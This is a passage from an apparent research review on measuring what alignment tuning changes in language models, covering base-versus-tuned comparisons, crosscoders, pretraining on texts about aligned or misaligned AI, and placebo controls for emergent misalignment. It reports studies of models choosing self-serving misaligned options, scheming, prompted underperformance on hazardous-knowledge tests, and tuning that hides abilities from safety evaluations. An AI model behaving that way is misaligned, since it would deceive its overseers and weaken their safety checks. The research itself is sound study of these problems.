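Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace with a quantity. Let θ be a model's parameters, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of reaching that score is

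C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters, so the measure puts prompting and fine-tuning on one scale. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics. Without help, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6%. The checkpoints came from the end of the first training stage, before midtraining, so midtraining data can't explain why the ability was so easy to reach.

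Getting the best scores from a pretrained model took far more information than getting them from a tuned one. Before tuning, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits for its best mathematics score and about 25 million for its best instruction-following score. After tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. However, the tuning data included training examples for both tests, which may account for some of that change.

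In this framework, both sides of the argument over superficiality are partly right. Pretraining makes good performance possible, since a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1% in mathematics with any program. But a short prompt brings out only some of what the model can do, so a prompted base model's performance is a poor measure of how much tuning could bring out.

Other recent tests suggest that the answer also depends on the kind of behaviour. They support the hypothesis for style. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used a small tuned model to insert a few typical assistant words, such as "Sure", into a 70-billion-parameter base model's replies. It reports that these words were enough to narrow the outputs to the range typical of tuned models. This supports the earlier point that some of the lost entropy is only uncertainty about the kind of text.

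The evidence on reasoning is less clear. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token-ranking test on reasoning tasks and found that reinforcement learning moved far fewer tokens away from the base model's preferences than supervised fine-tuning did. But a few shifted tokens in a long calculation can determine whether the answer is right. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than the earlier token comparisons implied, and Wu and colleagues' results also suggest this. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have been in the pretraining data, random rewards brought no reliable gain, while correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the limit they had measured for its base model.

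### Running both models in both formats

A researcher comparing a base model with its tuned version must either give both models the same prompt or give each its usual format. The same prompt puts at least one of the models outside its usual format. Using each model's usual format changes the prompt as well as the model, so any difference in behavior can't be attributed to tuning alone.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave 41 models identical prompts, then retested 21 tuned ones in their own templates in case the shared prompts had been unfair to them. A crossed design runs both the base and the tuned model in both formats. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested three of these four combinations on eight pairs of models. It prompted the models to talk about themselves, and another model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI".

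| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 12% | not tested |
| Tuned models | 36% | 53% |

The usual comparison, with each model in its own format, gives a difference of 41 points. Replacing the base parameters with tuned ones while keeping the prompts in plain text produces 24 of those points, and then giving the tuned models their template adds the other 17.

How to interpret the 17 points depends on the missing result, the base models' score with the template. If the base models also gained 17 points from the template, they would score 29%, and tuning would add 24 points in either format. If they stayed at 12%, tuning would add 41 points with the template. If the template resembled chatbot conversations in their training data and raised their score to 50%, tuning would add only 3 points with the template.

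The prompt format even reverses the apparent effect of tuning on claims to have feelings. Base models made such claims in 5.5% of replies, while tuned models made them in 15% without the template and 1% with it. Tuning therefore seems to suppress these claims when each model is used in its usual format, but to encourage them when both are given plain text. Both effects are real, so neither alone describes what tuning did to these models.

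Maczan also found an internal direction associated with disclaimers in three of the tuned models. Adding it without the template raised Gemma 2 9B's disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. However, the control also had an effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, where adding a random direction of the same size lowered the rate by 25 points.

Testing the base model in the chat format isn't always useful. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish in that format. The lack of disclaimers in this output isn't evidence of how likely the model is to disclaim. The paper suggests giving the base model examples in a matching format instead, but didn't test this.

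A result is much more convincing when it survives a change of format. In Shapira and colleagues' games, base models kept their lead in both shared formats. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared how well Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking. Tuned models agreed more at every model size, with and without the template. The template made the margin much larger for two of the tuned models, so the direction of the effect was more dependable than its size.

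### Should safety tests include the base model?

These problems affect tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Some safety researchers want developers to test base models as well as tuned ones, because tuning can teach a model not to display an ability that it still has. They compare this to a chess program whose trainers reward it for putting up a good fight but punish it for winning, which would make its results a poor measure of how well it could play. Some abilities may also be easier to see when the prompt follows the format of the pretraining data. For example, a language model may play better chess when the prompt looks like a published game record.

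Opponents reply that developers tune models to be better at most of the abilities that matter, including programming and working as agents. Base models do badly on long tasks even with many examples in the prompt, as METR, which evaluates AI systems, found with GPT-4's base model. For abilities that tuning suppresses, such as giving advice on weapons, opponents prefer to test a "helpful-only" model, tuned to do its best at every task without refusing.

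The opponents have the better case for using a helpful-only model as the main test. Liu and colleagues' score of zero shows how easily a base model can appear to lack an ability it has, so a low score is weak evidence that the ability is missing. But if a base model succeeds where the tuned model fails, the developer has found an ability that tuning hid. The base model is therefore a reasonable extra check, provided that nobody treats its failures as evidence of safety.

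### Features that only seem to be new

Looking inside the models might seem to avoid these questions of format. The crosscoder, introduced briefly above, reads both models' activations at the same layer for the same text and describes them with one dictionary of features:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ · bⱼ  and  h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ · cⱼ

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j is active, and it is the same for both models. The vectors bⱼ and cⱼ are the directions that represent the feature in the base model and the chat model. If bⱼ has zero length and cⱼ doesn't, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers had interpreted such features as concepts that tuning created.

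Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of them to the way people trained crosscoders. To keep the number of active features small, the standard method adds a penalty (an L1 loss) proportional to

Σ fⱼ · (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

This can go wrong in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, where the penalty erases a weak feature. In a simplified case with fⱼ fixed at 1, suppose a concept has strength s in a model and the crosscoder sets its length d to minimise (s − d)² + d. This gives d = s − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. If the concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, its lengths are 1.5 and zero, so it wrongly appears to be chat-only.

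The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same texts, though it can also use one feature for both models. The penalty is ‖b‖ + ‖c‖ either way, so it does not favor the shared version.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only feature was present in the base model's activations. They scaled the feature's chat direction to fit each model as well as possible, then divided the base model's scale by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had labelled chat-only failed this test.

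A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It doesn't penalize the length of a feature's direction, so weak directions no longer shrink to zero. It also keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so splitting a concept into two features uses two places where one would do. The remaining chat-only features were much easier to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another on questions about the model's feelings, and several on different kinds of requests that the model refuses.

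Even these features may not be new concepts, because the method can't distinguish something the model learned in tuning from an existing concept that tuning made active in new situations. Format also affects the comparison, since 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Tam's partisan probe had a related weakness, because Tam fitted it only to the tuned model.

The dictionary also leaves out much of what makes the chat model behave differently. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) inserted the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference into the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 60% of the gap in predictions. Inserting the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to capture also closed 60%. A dictionary trained directly on the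 difference between the two models' activations closed 88%.

They also built hybrids by replacing the base model's layers one after another with the chat model's. When asked who had trained them, early hybrids answered with ChatGPT and OpenAI, although Google had trained both models. The researchers guess that the chat layers indicated that the model was a chatbot, and the base layers supplied the chatbot name most common in their training data.

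### Splitting one response into two parts

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, relies on the fact that each layer of these networks adds something to a running hidden state x. At every layer, the method passes the tuned model's current state through both the tuned layer and the corresponding base layer:

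pretraining component = base layer's output
fine-tuning component = tuned layer's output − base layer's output

The two add up to exactly what the tuned layer does. TuCo adds up each component over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compares their sizes:

TuCo = ‖Σ fine-tuning‖ / (‖Σ pretraining‖ + ‖Σ fine-tuning‖)

A toy network with two layers, whose state is a single number, shows how this differs from comparing outputs. The state starts at 1. In the base model, layer 1 adds 1, and layer 2 adds whatever brings the state to 5. Tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 4.

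| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Tuned model | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The outputs are identical, so comparing them shows no effect. TuCo is 75%, because the fine-tuning component is 3 and the pretraining component is 1. This score reflects a real internal change that did not affect the output.

In the example, the base model on its own adds 4 in total, but the "pretraining component" is only 1, because layer 2 received a state that the base model would never have produced at that point. The component is what the base layers do to the tuned model's states, which can be quite different from what the base model would have done. The equation holds exactly for any pair of networks with matching layers, so its exactness doesn't show that the two parts correspond to separate mechanisms.

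Some evidence suggests that the measure tracks something useful. It was generally higher on chats than on web text, and in eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat scored higher than a randomly chosen web text at least 89% of the time. Making the fine-tuning component 25% larger throughout Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. That is possible, but enlarging the component creates a model that nobody trained, and inspecting the data would be a better test.

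TuCo also requires the parameters of both models, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial systems. Like any comparison with the base checkpoint, it counts assistant data from midtraining as part of pretraining.

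## Experiments that vary pretraining and tuning separately

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model keeps pretraining fixed. This can show what changed during tuning but not where a trait came from, because that depends on what would have happened with different pretraining.

Let Y(p, t) be some trait of a model with pretraining p and tuning t, such as how often it gives harmful advice, and let t = 0 mean no tuning. The usual comparison measures

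Y(p, t) − Y(p, 0)

To learn what pretraining contributes to the finished assistant, researchers need another base model with different pretraining, q, and the same tuning:

Y(p, t) − Y(q, t)

More careful tests of one base model and its tuned version don't help, because neither model provides Y(q, t). The effect of tuning can also depend on the pretraining. If tuning brings every model's rate of harmful advice to 10%, it lowers the rate by 40 percentage points in a model that starts at 50%, but by only 2 points in a model that starts at 12%. Someone who tested only the second model would conclude that tuning hardly mattered.

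### Changing what the corpus contains about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each, pretraining each on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtraining it on 50 billion more. One model got this text unfiltered. For another, a keyword blocklist removed documents about AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which was replaced with repeats of other documents.

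The other two models got the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

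| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four are base models in the ordinary sense, and they share at least 90% of their training text. But their rates on the article questions range from 9% to 51% before any tuning.

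### What the questions measure

The prompts told the base models that they were an AI, so the answers are predictions of what an AI would do given two options and a single turn. They don't show what the models would do as agents with real tools. The researchers had also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining so the base models could handle the format.

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The unfiltered model also had the strongest position bias, which pulls a score towards 50%, like the bias towards the letter "A" on the census questions. Position bias probably explains only a little of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. With most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, so position decided at most about a fifth of their answers. That much bias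 would raise a score of 31% to about 35%, not to 45%.

Filtering may not produce a neutral baseline. On a personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, although the same filter made it look better on another test. The researchers suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to chance. A model that has seen almost nothing about AI may be neutral in the sense of being ignorant, but it still has to give some answer when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

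The synthetic documents are a poor substitute for ordinary web text. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind from each article question, and the documents explain why the AI rejected the other option. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no documents of their own, shows that the model learned more than a list of answers. But those questions have the same format as the article questions and cover similar dangers. Fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, worked much less well.

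The fall from 45% to 9% therefore shows what concentrated, targeted text can do. The filtered model is better evidence about the web, but the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the model's lower score can't be attributed specifically to the removal of frightening stories.

### The same tuning on four base models

The researchers then tuned all four models in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. These are the rates of misaligned answers on the article questions:

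| Text about AI in training | Base | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, told it is an AI assistant | Tuned, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

After tuning, the model with the aligned documents was still 22 points below the unfiltered one when neither had a system prompt. The gap between their base models was 36 points, so about three-fifths of it remained.

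The same tuning lowered the rate by 24 points in one model and by 10 in another, made no difference in a third, and raised it by 4 in the last. If four companies had released these models and a researcher compared each with its base, the company that added stories about misaligned AI would seem to have by far the best alignment training, and the tuning at the company with the most aligned assistant would seem to have done harm.

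Ranking the base models by score does not give the same order as ranking the tuned models. The misaligned documents raised the base model's rate, but after tuning, that model had a lower rate than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to correct. The timing seems to matter. When they added such documents only in midtraining, the base model's rate was 67%, and tuning lowered it only to 45%, well above the unfiltered model's 35%.

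Prompts also complicate this comparison. The base models were told that they were an AI, so the fairest match is the tuned model with the "AI assistant" prompt. In that comparison, tuning lowered the unfiltered model's rate by 4 points instead of 10.

Adding only about 500 million tokens of aligned documents in midtraining, or 0.1% of all the training text, cut the base model's rate from 45% to 6%. After tuning, the rate was 24%, so less of the reduction remained than when the researchers added documents throughout pretraining.

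OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training. On the original questions, they ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps.

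On most of the chat tests, however, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the misaligned documents did better. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI notes that using more documents, using other kinds of document or training on them earlier might work better. For now, there is strong evidence that pretraining text changes answers to questions about AI, but only weak evidence that it changes how a reasoning model behaves in realistic work.

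### Swapping the instruction data

Because pretraining several models is expensive, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and swapped the instruction datasets their developers had used. They call this cross-tuning. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks.

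They fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, using a different random seed each time. The seed is a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people also make.

Each test compares two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the usual human bias, and zero means no systematic effect. The table gives average scores for two of the biases. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, measured here for logically valid arguments. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

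| | Belief bias, Tulu-2 | Belief bias, Flan | Loss aversion, Tulu-2 | Loss aversion, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias scores differ by about 0.3 between the base models and by 0.03 or less between the tuning datasets, so they depend mainly on the base model. Loss aversion scores depend mainly on the tuning data, differing by 0.19 or more between the datasets and by 0.07 or less between the base models. Someone who had only the pairings the developers released, OLMo with Tulu-2 and T5 with Flan, couldn't have separated the two influences.

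Before tuning, neither base model showed a significant belief bias (OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03). In a sense, tuning created the bias in both models, as a before-and-after comparison would suggest, but the direction of the bias depended on the base model, whichever dataset the researchers used. A base model's near-zero score can therefore hide a difference that appears only after tuning.

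Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, because models with the same base had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data. But both groupings separate the models only weakly. On a measure where 1 means perfect separation, grouping by base model scores 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scores 0.03.

The published averages suggest a more even division. Changing the base model moved a bias by 0.10 on average, and changing the dataset moved it by 0.07. The base model mattered more for 18 of the biases and the dataset for 13, with one tie. Changing only the random seed would produce differences of roughly 0.05, so the base model's effect is clearer than the dataset's.

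The experiment may also understate what tuning can do. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Google's fully fine-tuned version of T5 had a belief bias of 0.50, five times the average with LoRA. However, six fully fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models also grouped better by base model than by dataset, which partly addresses this concern. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the effect of "pretraining" here includes all three.

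### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked social stereotypes across more than 780 checkpoints. One of its tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 sentence pairs, such as a claim that old people can't learn new tricks and the same claim about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher length-adjusted probability.

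OLMo 2 1B scored 46% before any training and 58% after the first 7% of pretraining. It finished pretraining at 60% and stayed there after all its tuning. A comparison with the base model would show no effect of tuning on the overall score and would miss the bias that pretraining had already produced. But this test uses the probabilities of plain sentences, not replies in a chat. These scores could stay the same even if tuning taught a model to object when a user brings up a stereotype.

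The untrained network's scores also show that 50% isn't a safe definition of neutral. The network preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the pairs about gender but only 21% of those about religion. It had learned nothing, so these preferences must come from accidents of wording and the random starting parameters. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had risen to 43%. Anyone who took 50% as neutral would say that the model was biased against religious stereotypes, even though training had increased its preference for them by 22 points.

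To see how much base models vary by chance, Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters each. The models had the same training data and settings but different seeds, which changed their starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers also tested 25 models with a billion parameters each, pretrained on data that was mixed and filtered in different ways.

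| | Ten seeds, lowest to highest | Standard deviation | 25 recipes, lowest to highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 48.8–52.8% | 1.2 | 52.0–59.8% | 1.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 45.8–65.3% | 5.9 | 56.9–72.2% | 3.9 |
| StereoSet, overall | 56.6–59.5% | 0.8 | 59.4–63.7% | 1.1 |

The choice of data mattered, but perhaps less than the ranges suggest, because each recipe had only one model in this comparison. If seeds matter as much at a billion parameters as at 410 million, they would account for almost half of the variance between recipes on CrowS-Pairs. Some odd results may also be due to chance. A mixture of 75% DCLM and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than DCLM alone (61.9%) or Dolma alone (61.0%). The researchers take this as a sign that mixing has irregular effects, but two seeds could produce the 1.6-point gap between the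 mixture and DCLM.

Other effects depended on the corpus, so developers can't assume that a filter has the same effect on every base model. Keeping only the 10% of documents that one quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

### How large a difference has to be

Seed variation gives a rough test of whether a before-and-after difference means anything. The right seeds to use depend on the comparison.

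If a tuned model is compared with the base model it started from, the pretraining seed affects both and partly cancels. The main concern is then how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the tuning. As a rule of thumb, a change smaller than twice the standard deviation across tuning seeds could be luck. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, that standard deviation averaged about 0.1, so a single run would need to change a typical bias by about 0.2. Some biases varied far more. OLMo's three runs on Tulu-2 gave scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who did only one run might have reported either direction.

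If the two models come from different pretraining runs, nothing guarantees that their pretraining accidents cancel. For two independent runs with standard deviation s, about 95% of chance differences fall within

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

The Pythia figures give thresholds of 3.4 points for CrowS-Pairs overall and 16 points for physical appearance. These come from small models and ten seeds, so they are only a guide.

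Yahia and colleagues found that the Allen Institute didn't tune OLMo 2 1B Instruct from the base model it published. They compared the models' parameters using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The Instruct model had a median similarity of 0.995 with the last midtraining checkpoint but about zero with the published base, which suggests that the published base came from a separate training run.

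Using the wrong base can make tuning's effect look larger or smaller than it was. Tuning raised the physical appearance score by 3 points from the true starting point, but the increase looks like 10 points when measured from the published base. It lowered the sexual orientation score by 8 points, but the decrease looks like only 2 points from the published base. These categories have only 72 and 93 pairs, respectively, so even the true differences amount to two and seven pairs.

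The models in *Alignment Pretraining* had one seed each, because every run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the error bars cover different prompts but not different seeds. The fall from 45% to 9% is still far larger than any seed effect on the overall scores above. The rise from 45% to 51% with misaligned documents is much less certain, especially since it disappeared on the textbook questions. The 14-point effect of filtering is probably real, but a few more seeds would make it more convincing.

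### What a developer has already chosen

These experiments make it hard to treat a base model as a natural starting point, because some of a developer's choices about pretraining data, such as leaving the web's discussion of AI unfiltered, already affect alignment.

Pretraining choices can also affect how a model responds to later training. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this with small models and two variants of artificial data. The researchers varied the share of variant 2 in pretraining, then gave every model the same alignment training on variant 1.

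When the researchers later trained the models to misbehave on one hard task, the misbehaviour spread further in models that had seen more of variant 2, rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the change on the task itself. They consider a full version with natural language too expensive. But if the result carries over to natural language, two assistants with the same alignment training could respond quite differently to a customer's fine-tuning because their pretraining data differed.

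## Choosing a counterfactual baseline for an alignment intervention

The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, other things equal. For some trait Y, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses,

effect = Y(with the intervention) − Y(without it)

Developers of language models can observe outcomes both with and without an intervention, which doctors can never do in the same patient. They can copy a checkpoint, train one copy and leave the other alone. Deciding what "without the intervention" means is harder. A developer who leaves out safety training could stop training earlier or use the time to train on something else, and the two choices produce different models.

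Some studies of AI behaviour have no real comparison. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend, because many of the studies report only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour. Perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis, since quirks in the prompts and randomness in the outputs will cause some lapses in any model.

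A study can also have a control that doesn't address the question people care about. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model was prompted to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and in the control it was prompted to answer correctly. The model did worse when prompted to do badly, which shows the effect of the instruction but not whether models would hide their abilities without one.

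### All of tuning, or one part of it

Without any tuning, the developer would have had the base model, so the base model is the right comparison for measuring the total effect of all later training on that checkpoint, and it doesn't have to be neutral or representative. The researcher only needs the true parent checkpoint and prompts that are fair to both models.

The same comparison can give the wrong answer about a single ingredient of tuning. In the three pairs of models discussed earlier, tuning as a whole raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 42 points, from 48% to 90%. Now suppose the developers had run the same tuning without any safety examples, and the resulting models had refused only 10%, because they had learned to help with everything. The safety examples would then have added 80 points, and the rest of the tuning would have taken away 38:

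42 = 80 − 38

Anyone who credited the safety examples with the 42 points would miss almost half of what they did.

It gets more complicated when two ingredients do the same job. Suppose the safety training has two parts, written examples of refusals and a reward for refusing:

| Safety training | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 10% |
| Examples only | 88% |
| Reward only | 88% |
| Both | 90% |

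A part's effect depends on what else is in the recipe. Together, the two parts raise the refusal rate by 80 points. Adding either one alone raises it by 78 points, so removing one from the full recipe lowers it by only 2. The 2-point drop matters to a developer deciding whether to leave out one part, while the 78-point rise shows that each part can produce refusals by itself.

### A placebo for fine-tuning

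In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on bad medical advice, which played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help. They then gave it 93 prompts describing emergencies and counted how often it recommended urgent care. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy of the model with the same settings on correct medical advice.

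| | Recommends urgent care | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.0% | |
| After bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 points |
| After correct advice | 36.6% | +7.5 points |

The effect of the bad advice is 18.3 points against the starting model and 25.8 points against the placebo. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of this round of training and the second measures the effect of training on bad advice instead of good advice. Neither measures a distance from a base model, because Alibaba had already tuned the starting model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

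Correct medical advice is probably not an inert placebo, because it may well include advice to call an ambulance, which would raise the rate by itself. If so, part of the 25.8 points is the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. But the 7.5-point rise isn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 18.3), so the placebo may have had no effect.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a more inert control. Ciaperoni and colleagues used creative writing for this with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The starting model recommended urgent care in 46.2% of the emergencies, the creative-writing model in 48.4%, and the model trained on bad advice in 2.2%. The estimated effect of the bad advice is therefore similar with either baseline, about 44 points against the starting model and 46 against the creative-writing model. This is good evidence that fine-tuning itself had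 little effect and that the bad advice caused nearly all of the drop.

The control made more difference to another result. When the researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to each prompt, the starting model recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model trained on bad advice hardly changed, going from 2.2% to 3.2%. The creative-writing model showed no significant change either, and the two tuned models' responses to the added words differed by only 3.2 points, well within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that the loss of sensitivity isn't specific to the medical training. A comparison with the starting model alone would have suggested that the bad advice caused it.

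That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning in general reduces sensitivity. The confidence interval runs from −4.3 to 12.9 points for the creative-writing model and from 2.2 to 17.2 for the starting model. These overlap so much that fine-tuning on creative writing may not have changed sensitivity, and 93 prompts are too few to tell.

Explanations of a model's internals need controls too. In the small model, the researchers took the version trained on bad advice and replaced its activations at one late layer with those of the starting model. This raised its urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The same replacement in the placebo model lowered the rate from 36.6% to 28.0%. The researchers take the lack of a rise there as evidence that the layer's role is specific to the harmful change. But both rates ended closer to the starting model's 29.0%, which we would also expect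 if the layer held part of what any fine-tuning changes. Because the placebo model's fall wasn't significant, the experiment leaves both explanations open.

### Matched controls in eight models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of matched controls so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

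The paper calls the starting models "base models", but all eight had already been through instruction tuning. Its measure of change is the share of the remaining room that a model used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from misbehaving 60% of the time to 80% has a shift of 0.5, because 80% is halfway from 60% to 100%.

The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after control training, so nearly all of the change came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning on those prompts. Control training had some effect on deception, where the shift was −0.114, compared with 0.429 after harmful training. A model that starts at 60% would rise to 77% with the bad answers and fall to 55% with the good ones. As with the medical advice, good answers seem to have improved the models slightly, so the effect looks larger against the control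 (0.543) than against the starting model (0.429).

The control for insecure code was secure code, the only control that didn't reuse the harmful dataset's prompts. After training on it, the model Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.275, while no other control run went above 0.090. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed all of Ministral's shift in that test to insecure code. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on any code may have caused part of it. Chance is another possibility, since they trained each model only once on each dataset.

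EMERGE also checks whether the training worked at all. Two of the datasets directly teach behaviours that the benchmark measures, hallucination and sycophancy. Qwen3.8 27B had shifts of 0.000 and −0.001 on them. Its average shift across the whole benchmark was 0.001, so it looks immune to emergent misalignment, but it apparently hadn't learned even the behaviours it was trained on. EMERGE suggests this is because the training method could adjust the attention parameters in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma 4 31B, the next most resistant model, had also learned very little, with shifts of 0.010 and 0.053. These checks are rough, because they used only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy. Still, we can conclude little about a harmful dataset from a null result if the model never learned from it.

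Controls double the amount of training. The 13 datasets and eight models required 104 harmful runs and 104 control runs, which was feasible because each run trained only a small set of added parameters. Few developers would repeat the entire tuning of a commercial assistant for a control, and repeating it with several seeds would require even more training.

### Helpful-only models and earlier checkpoints

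A developer can estimate the effect of safety training more cheaply by comparing the released assistant with a helpful-only model, which is tuned to help without refusing. The helpful-only model shares its pretraining and most of its tuning with the assistant. Both can also use the same chat template, which avoids many of the problems with prompting a base model. The hypothetical model above that refused 10% of harmful requests would be a helpful-only model.

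Outsiders can rarely use a helpful-only model as a baseline, because only the developer can make one. The model may also differ from the assistant in more than the missing safety examples, because some developers might train it to comply with harmful requests. If the assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests, a model trained without the safety examples refuses 10%, and a model trained to comply refuses 2%, then the apparent effect of safety training is 80 points with the first baseline and 88 with the second. The extra 8 points come from the training for compliance. Anyone who reports a comparison with a helpful-only model should therefore say how the developer made it.

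When a developer has published a checkpoint from every stage, the cheapest baseline for one stage is the checkpoint just before it. That checkpoint is exactly what would have existed had the developer stopped there. The differences between stages also add up to the total:

(SFT − base) + (DPO − SFT) + (RL − DPO) = RL − base

Here SFT stands for the trait after supervised fine-tuning, and RL for the trait after reinforcement learning.

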